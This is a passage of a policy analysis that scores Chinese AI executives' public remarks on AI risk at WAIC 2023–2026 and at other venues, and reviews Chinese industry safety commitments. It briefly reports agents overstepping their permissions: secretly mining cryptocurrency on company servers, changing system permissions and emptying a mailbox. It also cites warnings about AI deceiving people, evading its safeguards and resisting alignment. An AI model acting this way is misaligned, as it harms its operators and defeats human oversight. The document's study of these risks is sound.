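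Yan then turned to AI's continuing improvement, to which he saw no limit. People face natural limits on how fast they can learn or work, he said, but AI does not. At MiniMax, "over 70% of our code and 90% of our data analysis" was now "supported or generated by AI". These figures are hard to interpret because "supported" could cover anything from a suggested line of code to a whole program. Yan concluded that better models help the company build still better ones. He said human labellers, who once gave models the right answers, had moved on to teaching them how to think. Models also learned by trial and error in coding tools and games, where clear goals let them keep improving.

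On the same stage, Hinton and Zheng Nanning gave warnings based on much the same observations that Yan treated as good news. Yan did not mention agents that might seek control.

Yan then asked whether one organisation would end up with a monopoly on AI, and gave three reasons why not:

- Companies train their models for different goals, such as reliability, emotional intelligence or imagination, so different kinds of model will survive side by side.
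- Advanced applications increasingly combine several specialised models, which makes it harder for any single model to dominate.
- Open-source models are catching up with the best closed ones.

The third reason is the strongest, because people who have downloaded an open model can keep using it no matter what the leading company does. The second is weaker, since one company could own all the specialised models or the software that coordinates them. All three reasons suited MiniMax, a start-up competing with much richer firms.

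He made a similar case about cost. He said models had hardly grown in a year and a half because users give up on slow ones. Companies were putting their extra computing power into research, where good ideas and well-designed experiments also count, so firms with fewer chips could keep up. He said the cost of running a leading model had fallen about tenfold in a year, and he expected another tenfold drop within a year or two. TechNode (2025) reported this forecast alongside a fierce price war, in which custom projects that sold for over 10 million yuan in 2023 were offered for as little as 200,000. But Yan also said that a chatbot conversation had used a few thousand tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) a year earlier, while one session with an agent could use millions. On those figures, an agent session would still cost far more than the old conversation, even after a tenfold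 price cut.

Yan ended with AGI, which he did not define. He said that MiniMax believed it would become a reality and that "it must serve the many, not the few". He was a little less confident in the next part of the transcript, which begins "If AGI is achieved". In that case, he said, no company would have done it alone. He said companies would build AGI together with their users and that it should belong to everyone.

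TMTPost's *AI Will Become More Accessible, and AGI Is Inevitable, Says MiniMax CEO* (2025) gives a more optimistic version of Yan's remarks than the transcript does. In it, he predicts that AGI "will definitely be realized" and will serve the broader public. In the transcript, he demands that AGI serve the many, which implies that it might not.

The words "risk", "safety" and "danger" do not appear in the transcript, and Yan does not raise these subjects in either press report. "Alignment" appears once, in his first argument against monopoly, where it means fitting a model to the values of the organisation that makes it. This is close to the usual meaning. Yan took for granted that alignment works and talked about which goals companies would choose, whereas safety researchers mostly ask whether it works at all and are much less confident that it does. Long and Wang (2026), in *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线*,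 report that Xiong Hui of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) told a WAIC forum a year later that the field was still very far from AI that does not want to do harm.

### Whether monopoly counts as a risk

Yan's only stated worry was that a few owners might control AI. There is a good case for counting this as a remark about risk. The science minister raised the same worry at the conference, and Yoshua Bengio told the 2026 science forum that machine intelligence would be seriously dangerous if its power served only a small group. A single company that owned systems able to outperform people at most work could have enormous economic and political power, and "who owns it?" would be one of the most important questions about AGI. On this reading, Yan scores 2, for an ordinary policy concern.

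The argument against giving him credit is that he raised monopoly mainly to dismiss it, which scores nothing on the scale. Most of what he said about it concerned competition between companies. He didn't describe anyone abusing a monopoly or ask for a safeguard against one. His line about the many and the few is closer to a real concern, but it also repeats the company's slogan, "Intelligence with Everyone".

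The second reading fits the scale better, so Yan scores 0. Either score is within the range that Chinese executives had reached two years before. Yan did not repeat his 2024 complaint about false answers.

### Xu Li on learning from the physical world

Xu Li of SenseTime spoke at the same main forum about where machines get their intelligence. In the transcript from SenseTime (2025), he said that early image-recognition systems got it from human labels. Labelling the roughly 14 million pictures behind Hinton's 2012 breakthrough would take one person about ten years. Language models get their intelligence from text, and one person would need about 100,000 years to write the text used to train OpenAI's GPT-3. (This is given as a thousandfold increase in the transcript, but it is ten thousandfold.) Xu expected the supply of text to run out by 2027 or 2028.

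His answer was to let AI learn by acting in the world, as children do. He described a 1963 experiment in which researchers joined two kittens with a rod. One could move freely, while the other was carried along and saw the same things. The kitten that moved freely learned much faster. But robots and cars need a vast amount of such experience, which is expensive to collect, so developers also train them in simulations.

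The faults he named were in these simulations. Videos made by AI can break the laws of physics, and he showed cars passing through one another at a junction and a white car driving over a black one. He also discussed how a self-driving car should cut into a line of traffic. If it is too cautious, it wastes time, and if it is too aggressive, it is more likely to crash. Two such cars might keep trying to outdo each other. He then launched KaiWu, a SenseTime model that can generate these scenes from seven camera angles.

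These are product faults, so Xu scores 1. He used "controllable" to describe videos in which the user can set the weather, light and traffic. He also said that models could already do "recursive self-learning to some degree" and that further self-learning was well worth pursuing. He saw self-learning, which Zheng considered a danger, as a way round the shortage of data. He gave no forecast about AGI.

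Xu is the only company leader with scored remarks from all three years. He had the same job throughout, and his scores were only 0, 1 and 1. In 2023 he spoke at his own company's forum, and the more prominent stage in 2025 could have made him more careful. He is still the clearest single case against the permission claim.

### Other company leaders in 2025

Yin Qi, who then ran the technology company Qianli, scores 0 for his conversation with the investor Duane Kuang of Qiming Venture Partners. According to zhangxinyue (2025), Yin rejected the Silicon Valley saying that founders jump off a cliff and build the plane on the way down, because AI now needs too much money and computing power. He expected operating systems to change fundamentally within 12 months and said that people would move "from human-controlled devices to human-machine collaboration". Premier Li Qiang had just told the conference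 that humanity must control AI. Yin was talking about phones and cars and probably didn't mean to contradict Li, but a speaker worried about losing control is unlikely to have chosen those words.

Several more business leaders joined a roundtable on 27 July that the city's foreign affairs office hosted and China Daily organised. The discussion covered "tech for good" and Shanghai's role in AI governance, so risk would have been relevant. In the Shanghai Municipal People's Government's account, *AI visionaries converge in Shanghai to chart the future of innovation* (2025), however, the company speakers mostly praise AI and the city. Wang Lei, the chairman of Wenge Tech, said that DeepSeek had helped make AI available to more people by publishing its model. Jeff Shi, who runs SenseTime's Asia-Pacific business, said his company had learned about the "challenges and rewards of AI adoption" and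 wanted to share this with customers. Both score 0. Zhu Guangxiang, a product manager at Baidu and so not a company leader, wanted AI to be a "technology carnival for all". The account is short and promotional, and an official writing it would have had little reason to include a warning.

The comparison does not cover any 2025 speeches by leaders of Zhipu, StepFun, Unitree, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu or Huawei. These leaders may have spoken about serious risks or not mentioned risk at all.

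### Three years compared

The table lists only Chinese leaders in post. It leaves out company policy staff and foreign executives, including Elon Musk, who reached step 4 in 2023.

| Year | Speaker | Gravest risk reported | View of AGI | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Tang Daosheng (Tencent) | Data leaks, privacy and ethics | None reported | 2 |
| 2023 | Yang Hua (CloudWalk) | Loss of some jobs | None reported | 2 |
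| 2023 | Tang Xiao'ou (SenseTime) | None | Doubted that machines could surpass people | 0 |
| 2023 | Xu Li (SenseTime) | None | None reported | 0 |
| 2023 | Hu Houkun (Huawei), Wang Haifeng (Baidu), He Xiaodong (JD.com), Yang Zhilin (Moonshot AI) | None | None reported | 0 |
| 2024 | Zhang Wang (SenseTime, ethics chair) | Innovation going the wrong way | None reported | 2 |
| 2024 | Xu Li (SenseTime) | Tools with unknown weaknesses | None reported | 1 |
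| 2024 | Yan Junjie (MiniMax), He Zhengyu (Ant Group) | False answers | None reported | 1 |
| 2024 | Xu Peng (Ant Group) | None | Multimodal models are the right path to it | 0 |
| 2024 | Zhang Peng (Zhipu) | None | Wanted machines that think | 0 |
| 2024 | Robin Li (Baidu), Jing Xiandong (Ant Group), Zhang Ping'an (Huawei), Wu Yunsheng and Jiang Jie (Tencent), Hu Shiwei (4Paradigm) | None | None reported | 0 |
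| 2025 | Xu Li (SenseTime) | Faulty simulations and car crashes | None | 1 |
| 2025 | Yan Junjie (MiniMax) | None (raised monopoly but thought it unlikely) | Will become a reality and must serve the many | 0, or 2 if monopoly counts |
| 2025 | Yin Qi (Qianli) | None | None reported | 0 |
| 2025 | Jeff Shi (SenseTime), Wang Lei (Wenge Tech) | None | None reported | 0 |
| 2025 | Leaders of Zhipu, StepFun, Unitree, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei | Not checked | Not checked | Not scored |

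Remarks about AGI became bolder, from Tang Xiao'ou's doubts in 2023 to Yan's confidence in 2025. Only a handful of people discussed AGI, and the evidence for 2025 comes from Yan alone. But the trend fits the technology's progress and executives' commercial interests, since a company that expects AGI sounds like a good investment.

None of these speakers connected AGI with a danger above step 2. Yan thought the approach of AGI made it more important that everyone could afford it. But according to the trade newspaper China Electronics News (2025), Andrew Yao, a scientist at the same conference, said that AGI seemed to be arriving sooner than people had imagined and that safety therefore mattered more.

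The risk column did not change between 2023 and 2025, as it should have if official attention had freed executives to discuss graver risks. The 2025 sample is too small to rule out a bold speech by someone else, but it includes the full texts of speeches by two chief executives, both given at the main forum, which senior officials watched most closely.

### Yin Qi at the 2026 conference

In July 2026, Xi Jinping referred to loss of control, which gave company leaders an official phrase for the most serious step on the scale. Yin Qi, by then chairman of both StepFun and Qianli, spoke at the main forum the same day about AI agents entering the physical world through phones, cars and robots.

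The fullest account of Yin Qi's 2026 keynote is 每日经济新闻's *印奇在 WAIC 2026 开幕式主论坛发表主题演讲* (2026), which appeared in a business newspaper's promotional column and reads like a company release. Yin said AI had gone from tasks lasting a few seconds to working independently for tens of hours, and that the industry stood at the foot of the AGI peak. He expected agents to have their own identities and credit records, and to find partners and complete deals on their own.

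Yin then asked whom an agent acts for and who is responsible for what it does. He said the industry also had to ensure that agents' identities were trustworthy, their permissions controllable and their behaviour traceable, which he thought would take new technology, new forms of governance and a new social contract. "Controllable" here means that someone can limit what an agent is allowed to do, which is closer to real human control than what the stock policy phrase usually means. But Yin did not describe an agent escaping those limits, so he scores 2.

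That is two steps higher than in 2025, and the largest rise for any Chinese leader with scores from more than one year. Part of the rise may be due to which remarks were reported. The news report by 郑 (2026), in *直击WAIC*, includes the questions about responsibility but not the remark about AGI. STAR Market Daily's *阶跃星辰董事长印奇* (2026) and City News Service's *Inside WAIC 2026* (2026) include the AGI remark but not the questions, and anyone who read only those two would give him a 0. The accounts also differ on when AI crosses the "critical threshold" he described. In one it already has, in another it is doing so now, and in a third it will by the end of the year. His 2025 score is based on a single partial report, so he may have raised similar questions then.

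Officials may have influenced the rise, if it is real, but Yin's prepared speech can hardly have been a response to Xi's. Chinese ministries had issued rules on agents in May, according to HK01's *管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026). The conference's 15 points of consensus, listed in HK01's *世界AI大會提15項共識* (2026), call for clear limits on what agents may decide and ways to trace their behaviour. Yin's questions closely match this agenda. The same list says that frontier AI could threaten power, finance and transport systems and that leading companies must develop it prudently, but none of the four accounts reports Yin discussing that danger.

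He had other reasons to raise the subject. That day StepFun launched a phone with a built-in agent and advertised safety as one of the agent's three main features. Agents had also started to cause trouble. HK01 reports incidents in 2026 in which agents changed system permissions at night, secretly used company servers to mine cryptocurrency and emptied the mailbox of a head of safety. A company selling agents would have to reassure customers about such incidents whatever officials said. Someone at StepFun had probably thought about graver risks too, since one of its co-founders had signed the Shanghai Consensus the year before.

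### Moonshot AI and others in 2026

Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on the day of Xi's speech. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and the company called it the world's largest open-source model. Global Times' *Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3* (2026) quotes an unnamed representative who said that more parameters let a model "understand more, think deeper and answer more accurately" but named no risk. Samm Sacks, writing for DigiChina, found the company's stand at WAIC rather bare, with a prize draw for free tokens. There is no record of Yang Zhilin or another Moonshot leader speaking there, so the company's position on loss of control at the conference is unknown. The same is true of MiniMax, which was showing its latest model.

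The release raised a safety question that others were discussing in Shanghai. In another contribution to DigiChina, Kendra Schaefer noted that publishing models becomes riskier as they become more powerful. Sören Mindermann, a researcher at Cambridge, told the science forum that what matters is how developers open their models. He suggested removing the most dangerous knowledge about pandemics from the training data, because it is hard to remove from a trained model. He also wanted cloud companies to check users' identities before giving them access to high-risk capabilities. Identity checks would be less effective for an open model like Kimi K3, because anyone with enough computing power can run a copy without a cloud company. A Moonshot executive could have usefully addressed either proposal, but Long and Wang's report on the forum quotes no company leader.

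Two other executives talked about applications and score 0. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, complained at his company's stand that businesses were wasting AI on basic customer service and fortune-telling. He wanted it in "the most crucial role within an enterprise", helping the chief executive make strategic decisions. Chen Minyi, a vice-president of Lenovo, said her company's AI agent for football had cut post-match analysis from two days to under two hours.

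People from outside company management again gave the more serious warnings. At the science forum, Gao Xinbo of Xidian University said that AI able to reason, plan and use tools could find the gaps in its safeguards and deceive people strategically. HK01 reports that Concordia AI, after monitoring 47 advanced models, warned of systems that find and attack weaknesses in software and of AI that improves itself in unpredictable ways. Yang Xiaofang, a senior specialist in agent security at Alibaba, told the conference that companies should analyse how agents behave and manage them throughout a project. Her remarks came closer to the subject of loss of control than any chief executive's on record, but she was not a company leader and is not reported to have named it.

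According to the episode notes for Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026), the focus of China's safety community has moved from bias and deepfakes towards loss of control and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The same notes describe the exhibition as a snapshot of an entire economy adding AI to its products. The safety community and the exhibiting companies apparently still had different priorities in 2026, much as they had in 2024.

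Only three Chinese company leaders are on record at the 2026 conference, too few to show how the industry responded to Xi. They also had little or no time to react to his speech, although Xiaomeng Lu pointed out in DigiChina that Xi had spoken about AI safety at some length a few days earlier. The session most likely to contain a counterexample was a 19 July forum on agents that escape human control and how to handle such an emergency. The Indian news agency IANS (2026) reports that leading Chinese and foreign AI companies took part, but does not name them or describe what they said.

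## The same leaders on other stages

A company leader who names no danger at WAIC may be holding back in front of officials, or may see little to fear. Comparing the speech with the same person's remarks elsewhere helps to show which. This is a stronger test than comparing different executives, because the speaker's temperament, employer and commercial interests stay mostly the same. If the permission claim is right, leaders should score higher at WAIC than on other stages at about the same time.

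Such pairs can still mislead. Customers, investors and ministers want to hear different things, a session on innovation calls for a different speech from one on trust, and an interviewer may ask about a danger the speaker would never have raised. A founder may also have changed his mind about AI between speeches two years apart. The ideal pair would be two prepared speeches on the same theme, a few weeks apart, one of them in Shanghai. No Chinese leader in this comparison has a pair that quite fits, but Robin Li of Baidu comes closest.

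### Robin Li in Tianjin and Shandong

Li spoke at two official conferences less than six weeks apart in 2023, shortly before that year's WAIC. The first was the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin, which the city hosts with central ministries. The second was the Nishan Dialogue in Qufu, Shandong province. Its host, the World Internet Conference, is formally an international organisation, but its founders include two Chinese state internet agencies as well as Alibaba and Tencent.

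On 18 May, Li spoke in Tianjin at a session on innovation and development. China Daily's *Baidu CEO* reports that he expected large models to create jobs rather than reduce employment, and that he thought stagnation was a greater danger to humanity than the uncertainty innovation brings. The journalist Li Dan (2023) reports in *Robin Li* that Robin Li gave the example of the car, which put carriage drivers out of work but whose industry now employs 30 million people in China alone. Li Dan also quotes him as saying that the greatest threat came from the unpredictable risks of "not inventing, not creating, and not making progress".

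The example supports his point about jobs better than his point about danger. Societies recovered from the end of the horse-drawn carriage, but people who fear losing control of AI worry about a mistake that nobody could correct.

Li scores 0 for this speech. Pandaily's *Baidu's Robin Li Says AI Cannot Replace Humans* reports that he brought up the worry about unemployment himself, but he did so mainly to reassure people. A lenient reader could give him a 2, the score Yang Hua of CloudWalk got at WAIC that July for saying that AI would take some jobs away. Li was just as cheerful eight days after this speech at the Zhongguancun Forum, another official event, in Beijing, where he predicted that within ten years half the world's jobs would consist of writing instructions for AI.

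He sounded more careful at Nishan on 26 June. According to China Daily's *Building secure, trusted AI* (2023), he called for laws, institutions and ethical standards, and said AI development should prioritize risk prevention. He named no particular harm, so these remarks score 2.

Both conferences had official backing, so the theme explains the difference better than the host does. Ma Qing, also of China Daily, lists the security and trustworthiness of AI among the main topics at Nishan, and other company chairmen discussed them too. *AliCloud, Baidu, and 360 Bosses 'See Eye to Eye'* (Lv and Liu, 2023) reports that Zhang Yong, who ran Alibaba's cloud business, said building safe and reliable AI had become the industry's consensus. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security software company 360, wanted models to be secure, reliable and controllable. He posted a photograph of himself with Li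 and Zhang and wrote, "We three pals see eye to eye." Zhang and Zhou also score 2.

Li's change of tone was probably smaller than the two China Daily reports suggest. Most of his Nishan speech was about products, judging by Li Dan's second article, also headed *Robin Li* (2023). Robin Li said Baidu's new model, Ernie 3.5, trained twice as fast as the previous version, and he called it a security upgrade as well as a technical one. Even his remarks on risk were partly about giving developers freedom to experiment. Lv and Liu report that he wanted developers to have a mechanism for tolerating flaws and correcting errors, to balance regulation and development. Chinese officials use similar language about forgiving honest mistakes, so Li may also have been asking for leniency.

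If organisers can raise an executive's score by choosing a theme, they are, in a mild sense, giving executives permission to talk about risk. But none of the three chairmen went above step 2, and Tang Daosheng of Tencent reached the same level at WAIC ten days later in a speech about selling custom models.

### Robin Li abroad and in interviews

That summer Li thought officials were becoming keener on building AI. Baidu had just become a leader of a government task force on standards for large models, and he told TIME's *Robin Li* that the group's mood had "morphed into a more build-than-regulate mindset". The interview appeared after Baidu opened its chatbot to the public on 31 August. In October, Xi Jinping announced his Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for human control. The following month, Li complained about the money and computing power going into AI, calling the building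 of so many competing models an "enormous waste of social resources", as Confino (2023) reports in *Building AI models is an 'enormous waste of social resources'*.

Li's visit to Paris in May 2024 is the closest match to a WAIC speech, because he spoke at the Shanghai industry plenary only six weeks later. On 22 May he appeared at VivaTech, a large commercial technology fair, with Maurice Lévy, the chairman of the advertising group Publicis. "The fear is that AI technology isn't improving fast enough," Li said, according to Yicai Global's *AI Tech Is Not Improving Fast Enough, Baidu CEO Says*. He disagreed with people who expected AGI in two to five years and thought it would probably take more than ten. He didn't define AGI in that account, but he talked about AI "as good as humans", which he thought could make up for a small population by giving a country like France the productivity of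 eight billion people.

This scores 0, the same as Li's speech in Shanghai. The day before, as a guest of President Emmanuel Macron at the Élysée Palace, he had said that companies such as Baidu must make sure AI develops in a socially responsible way. That scores 2, by the same standard used for Sassine Ghazi of Synopsys, who scored 2 at WAIC that summer. So Li did adjust his remarks when he was with officials, but he did it for the French president too, and only by adding a sentence that almost any executive would agree with.

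His view that progress was too slow had hardly changed since Tianjin a year earlier. He may well believe it, but it is also convenient for someone selling AI. If AGI is more than ten years away, there is little reason to warn a business audience about losing control of it.

Li answered a direct question about AI's dangers in February 2025, during a conversation with Omar Sultan AlOlama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. World Governments Summit's *Baidu's Robin Li discusses AI innovation, cost efficiency, next technological leap* (2025) reports that he acknowledged concerns about rapid technological change and whether regulation was ready for it. He said Baidu's driverless taxis were much safer than human drivers, but regulation was still a major obstacle. Launching the service in a new city took about two weeks of work, he said, but regulatory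 requirements typically extended the whole process to six months.

The Hong Kong news agency ET Net reports that Li also said the public had little tolerance for accidents involving self-driving cars, so Baidu had to put passengers' safety first, and that one accident could badly shake public confidence. A crash is a product fault, so this scores 1. The question about risk was open, and he could easily have mentioned weapons or loss of control, but in both accounts he talked about taxis and permits.

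### Yan Junjie before investors and the premier

Yan Junjie's company, MiniMax, listed its shares in Hong Kong on January 9, 2026. Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China's Premier* quotes his speech at the ceremony, in which he said that a group of young people had started from scratch and now served more than 200 million users. He mentioned no dangers in the quoted passage, as one would expect on the first day of trading.

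Yan also gave an interview to the Chinese edition of Global Times after the listing. He explained that the company's name comes from minimax, a decision rule in game theory that minimizes the worst possible loss. He used the name to describe the doubt and conflict that come with real innovation, but did not discuss worst cases in AI. He also said that the company's "agent interns" wrote code and screened job applicants' CVs, but did not mention that the screening could be biased. These answers score 0.

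Ten days after the listing, Yan spoke at a symposium that Premier Li Qiang held to collect opinions on the government's annual work report and the next five-year plan. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, also spoke there. He had warned about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse at WAIC the previous July. The symposium would have been a good place to raise a serious concern about AI, since the premier was asking for advice and journalists would not quote each speaker. But the official summary, which Geopolitechs translated, merges everyone's remarks into a few sentences about economic progress, so it doesn't show whether Yan warned about AI or Yu repeated his warning.

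Among the remarks that can be scored, Yan's highest undisputed level is 1, for complaining at WAIC in 2024 about false answers. That is higher than his level elsewhere, as the permission claim predicts, but it is weak support for the claim because founders don't need an official's encouragement to admit that chatbots make mistakes.

### Founders and researchers at AGI-Next

Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted a meeting called AGI-Next in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Zhipu's founder Tang Jie convened it, and the speakers were people who build models. Although Tsinghua is a state university, any executives who kept fears about AGI to themselves at WAIC might have voiced them here. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates about half the transcript into English, so the editors may have cut relevant remarks.

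Tang, who is also Zhipu's chief scientist, talked about making machines think like people. He said computers can store more than people, write more complex logic and search faster, and that these abilities together might produce "superintelligence" that exceeds humans in some areas. He wanted models to keep criticising and improving themselves, and to be able to explain their own behaviour and goals. He thought they might one day become conscious. Much the same prospect had alarmed Zheng Nanning at WAIC six months earlier, but Tang presented it as a research plan.

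Tang said the Americans kept most of their models closed, so their lead over Chinese models might still be widening, even though some people thought the Chinese models had moved ahead. He scores 0 because he described no danger from AI.

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI came closer to discussing catastrophe. ChinaTalk only summarises his talk, which was mostly about technical methods. Near the end, he quoted a conversation with Kimi, his company's model, about why people should keep developing AGI. Kimi's answer was that giving it up would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress. Yang evidently knew that people were afraid and thought the fear worth answering. But he mentioned no specific danger and favoured continuing development, so he scores 0, as he did at WAIC in 2023.

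The argument he quoted is also incomplete because it covers only two options, building AGI and giving it up forever. Most people who worry about AGI want developers to solve certain safety problems first or to go more slowly.

In the panel discussion, "risk" mostly meant the willingness to try uncertain research, which several speakers wanted more of. When the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, called the question "dangerous". He said speakers at such occasions are not supposed to pour cold water on things, then put the chance at 20 per cent, which he considered very optimistic. Speakers at a company-run event evidently also feel some pressure to say what the audience wants to hear, though Lin resisted it when asked about national competition.

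Again, it was a scientist who raised the gravest subject. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, who closed the meeting, said that people wanted AI to do more and more but feared that it would surpass them and become an independent actor. He said they feared a conscious machine most. He added that people running companies "may not need to think that far ahead", though they did have to consider alignment and governance. No official had assigned the topics, but Zhang clearly divided them between scientists and executives.

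Zhang's own remarks changed considerably. At WAIC in 2023 he complained that ChatGPT had invented the lyrics of his university's song, a remark that scored 1. At AGI-Next he came close to step 4, although he was describing other people's fears as much as his own. The two and a half years between the speeches and AGI-Next's focus on AGI are better explanations for the change than who hosted the events. If a state-hosted forum made people bolder, he should have been bolder at WAIC.

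### The pairs side by side

| Leader | Date | Venue | Host | Gravest risk reported | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Li, Baidu | 18 May 2023 | World Intelligence Congress, Tianjin | City and central ministries | None; stagnation is worse | 0 |
| | 26 June 2023 | Nishan Dialogue, Shandong | World Internet Conference, with government backing | Unspecified risks that need prevention | 2 |
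| | 21 May 2024 | Élysée Palace, Paris | President of France | Irresponsible development | 2 |
| | 22 May 2024 | VivaTech, Paris | Commercial organisers | None; progress is too slow | 0 |
| | July 2024 | WAIC | City and central ministries | None | 0 |
| | February 2025 | World Governments Summit, Dubai | United Arab Emirates | Accidents with driverless taxis | 1 |
| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | July 2024 | WAIC | City and central ministries | False answers | 1 |
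| | July 2025 | WAIC | City and central ministries | None (raised monopoly but thought it unlikely) | 0, or 2 if monopoly counts |
| | 9 January 2026 | Listing ceremony | Hong Kong stock exchange | None | 0 |
| | 19 January 2026 | Symposium, Beijing | Premier Li Qiang | His remarks are unpublished | Not scored |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot AI | July 2023 | WAIC | City and central ministries | None | 0 |
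| | 10 January 2026 | AGI-Next, Beijing | Tsinghua and Zhipu | None; fear must not stop progress | 0 |
| Zhang Peng, Zhipu | July 2024 | WAIC | City and central ministries | None | 0 |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | 10 January 2026 | AGI-Next, Beijing | Tsinghua and Zhipu | None | 0 |

The two Zhipu entries are a weaker comparison because they concern different people. Someone at the company had certainly considered severe risks, since Zhipu signed the safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Xu Li of SenseTime, who has the best record at WAIC, can't be compared across venues because none of his remarks from elsewhere are included here.

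No leader in the table named a danger above step 2 anywhere. If officials in Shanghai were holding these leaders back, the leaders would probably have used at least slightly stronger language in Paris, in Dubai or among fellow researchers. The lack of it counts against the permission claim, and also against the assumption behind it, that Chinese executives have grave worries which officials could free them to express.

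Chinese founders are still within the government's reach when they speak abroad, though. The Chinese press reported Li's remarks in Paris within two days, and Baidu's business depends on Chinese regulators wherever he speaks. He could have been equally cautious everywhere, which would have produced the same remarks.

### Jack Ma at the Bund Summit

The best-known reason for such caution is a speech Jack Ma gave in Shanghai on 24 October 2020. Ma had left his posts at Alibaba but still controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company that was about to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. The sale was due to raise about $34 billion, a world record.

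Ma spoke at the Bund Summit, a finance conference. The main organiser, the China Finance 40 Forum, is a think tank whose members include senior financial officials, so the summit was close to the state but, unlike WAIC, was not a government event. Vice-President Wang Qishan addressed it by video the same day and stressed financial safety. Ma then told an audience that included regulators that China's banks had a "pawnshop" mentality because they lent mainly against collateral. He compared the Basel Accords, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold, to a club for old people. He also complained that officials were managing new kinds of finance with yesterday's methods.

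On 2 November, financial regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives and published draft rules that would have made companies like Ant put much more of their own money into the loans they arranged. The Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to start, and Ant then halted the Hong Kong listing too. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi had personally decided to stop the listing. Ma stayed out of public view until January 2021.

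The timing makes it very likely that the speech contributed. It probably wasn't the only cause, because regulators already had concerns about Ant's lending and can hardly have written detailed rules from scratch in nine days.

Any founder who saw this learned that a speech in Shanghai could have severe consequences. Jing Xiandong, Ant's chairman, was one of the two executives summoned with Ma, and he mentioned no AI risks when he spoke at WAIC in 2024. He had more reason than most to be careful, although he was also there to promote Ant's agents.

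But Ma's case is a poor guide to what would happen to an executive who warned about AI. He told regulators that they were doing their job badly and asked for looser rules on a business he controlled, less than two weeks before its shares were due to start trading. An executive who says that powerful AI could escape human control is usually asking for more oversight, and is agreeing with something officials have said. The official press could discuss this risk even before Xi announced his initiative in October 2023. A week before WAIC 2023, *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023), an article in the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, quoted the American physicist Max Tegmark on the need not to go "so fast that we lose control" and called for AI aligned with human intentions and values.

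Official agreement would give a speaker only limited protection. A founder could repeat Tegmark's general point quite safely. But one who said China's own safety rules were failing, or that the country should slow down while the United States raced ahead, would be criticising policy, as Ma did.

In Dubai, Robin Li complained that the need for regulators' approval was holding back technology that was ready for use, a subject closer to Ma's than to Tegmark's. He was much politer than Ma and named no agency, and Baidu is not known to have suffered for it. But if Li was willing to complain about regulators in front of another country's minister of state, fear of officials doesn't convincingly explain why he didn't mention the graver risks of AI, which Chinese officials had already acknowledged.

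## What companies signed

In December 2024, MiniMax and 16 other Chinese companies promised to put someone in charge of AI safety, test their models before release and tell the public about possible risks. Seven months later, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, did not use the word "safety" in his WAIC keynote. A few Chinese executives have also signed much graver warnings than any Chinese company leader is known to have given at the conference.

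### The domestic commitments

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, announced the promises with CAICT. The text has six parts (China AI Industry Alliance, 2024). Companies commit to setting up a safety team with a named leader, and to red-teaming their models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses, before each release or update. They also commit to protecting training data and customers' data, securing the hardware and software their systems run on, and explaining what their models can and cannot do. The sixth part covers research into newer risks.

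The twelve Chinese leaders on record at the 2024 conference came from eight companies, and all eight signed the commitments five months later. For large models, the commitments prioritize testing general reasoning and reliability in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. They don't include checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon or would deceive its operators. Companies set their own "realistic" safety baselines, with no deadline and no level of danger at which they must stop. These duties probably didn't worry the signatories much, since a company that sells models to banks and hospitals already has good commercial reasons to do most of this.

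The most serious wording is in the sixth part, a request for companies to study "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and in AI with a physical body, such as robots. "Uncontrollable" could refer to systems escaping human control. But it comes right after bias and discrimination and isn't explained, so the clause scores 2 under the rule for the word "controllable".

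CnAISDA released a revised version at its new safety plenary on 26 July 2025. Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site, reposted the full text from CAICT. The sixth part now commits companies to assessing how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields" and to preventing its misuse in "high-risk scenarios". It no longer mentions agents, robots or uncontrollable elements, the last of which was the closest phrase to loss of control. Concordia AI saw slightly more emphasis on frontier safety but noted that the text does not define the risks. The clause still scores 2, because a high-risk scenario could mean a hospital as well as a weapons laboratory. A reader who interprets it in light of Yu Xiaohui's warning about weapons at the same session could give it a 3.

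CAICT knew about the graver dangers when it led this work, and it used stronger language in its own research than in the promises it collected from companies. Concordia AI found that CAICT's reports in September and December 2024 discussed both loss of control and chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. A CAICT report in November 2025 listed "alignment resistance" and AI that becomes self-aware among the frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

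A new seventh part commits companies to joining international dialogues on AI safety and sharing what they learn about identifying and reducing risks. They also promise to teach the public about AI and help close the gap between people who can use it and people who can't. These commitments are similar to the diplomatic message of the Action Plan, which came out the same day.

### Twenty-two names and an unclear list

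By the time of the 2025 conference, a website run by CAICT and the alliance listed 22 signatories, up from the original 17. According to Concordia AI, the new ones were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of the five is mainly a developer of large models. StepFun and Moonshot AI, which mainly develop such models, were not among the 22.

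It is unclear how many companies had accepted the revised text. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek, one of the original signatories, was absent from the second round, while Concordia AI says the five newcomers joined all 17. Both could be right. The revised text is written in the name of CnAISDA's members, which are mostly research institutions, and lists no companies. The website's examples of good practice also relate to six commitments rather than seven. The 22 companies may therefore have signed only the original version.

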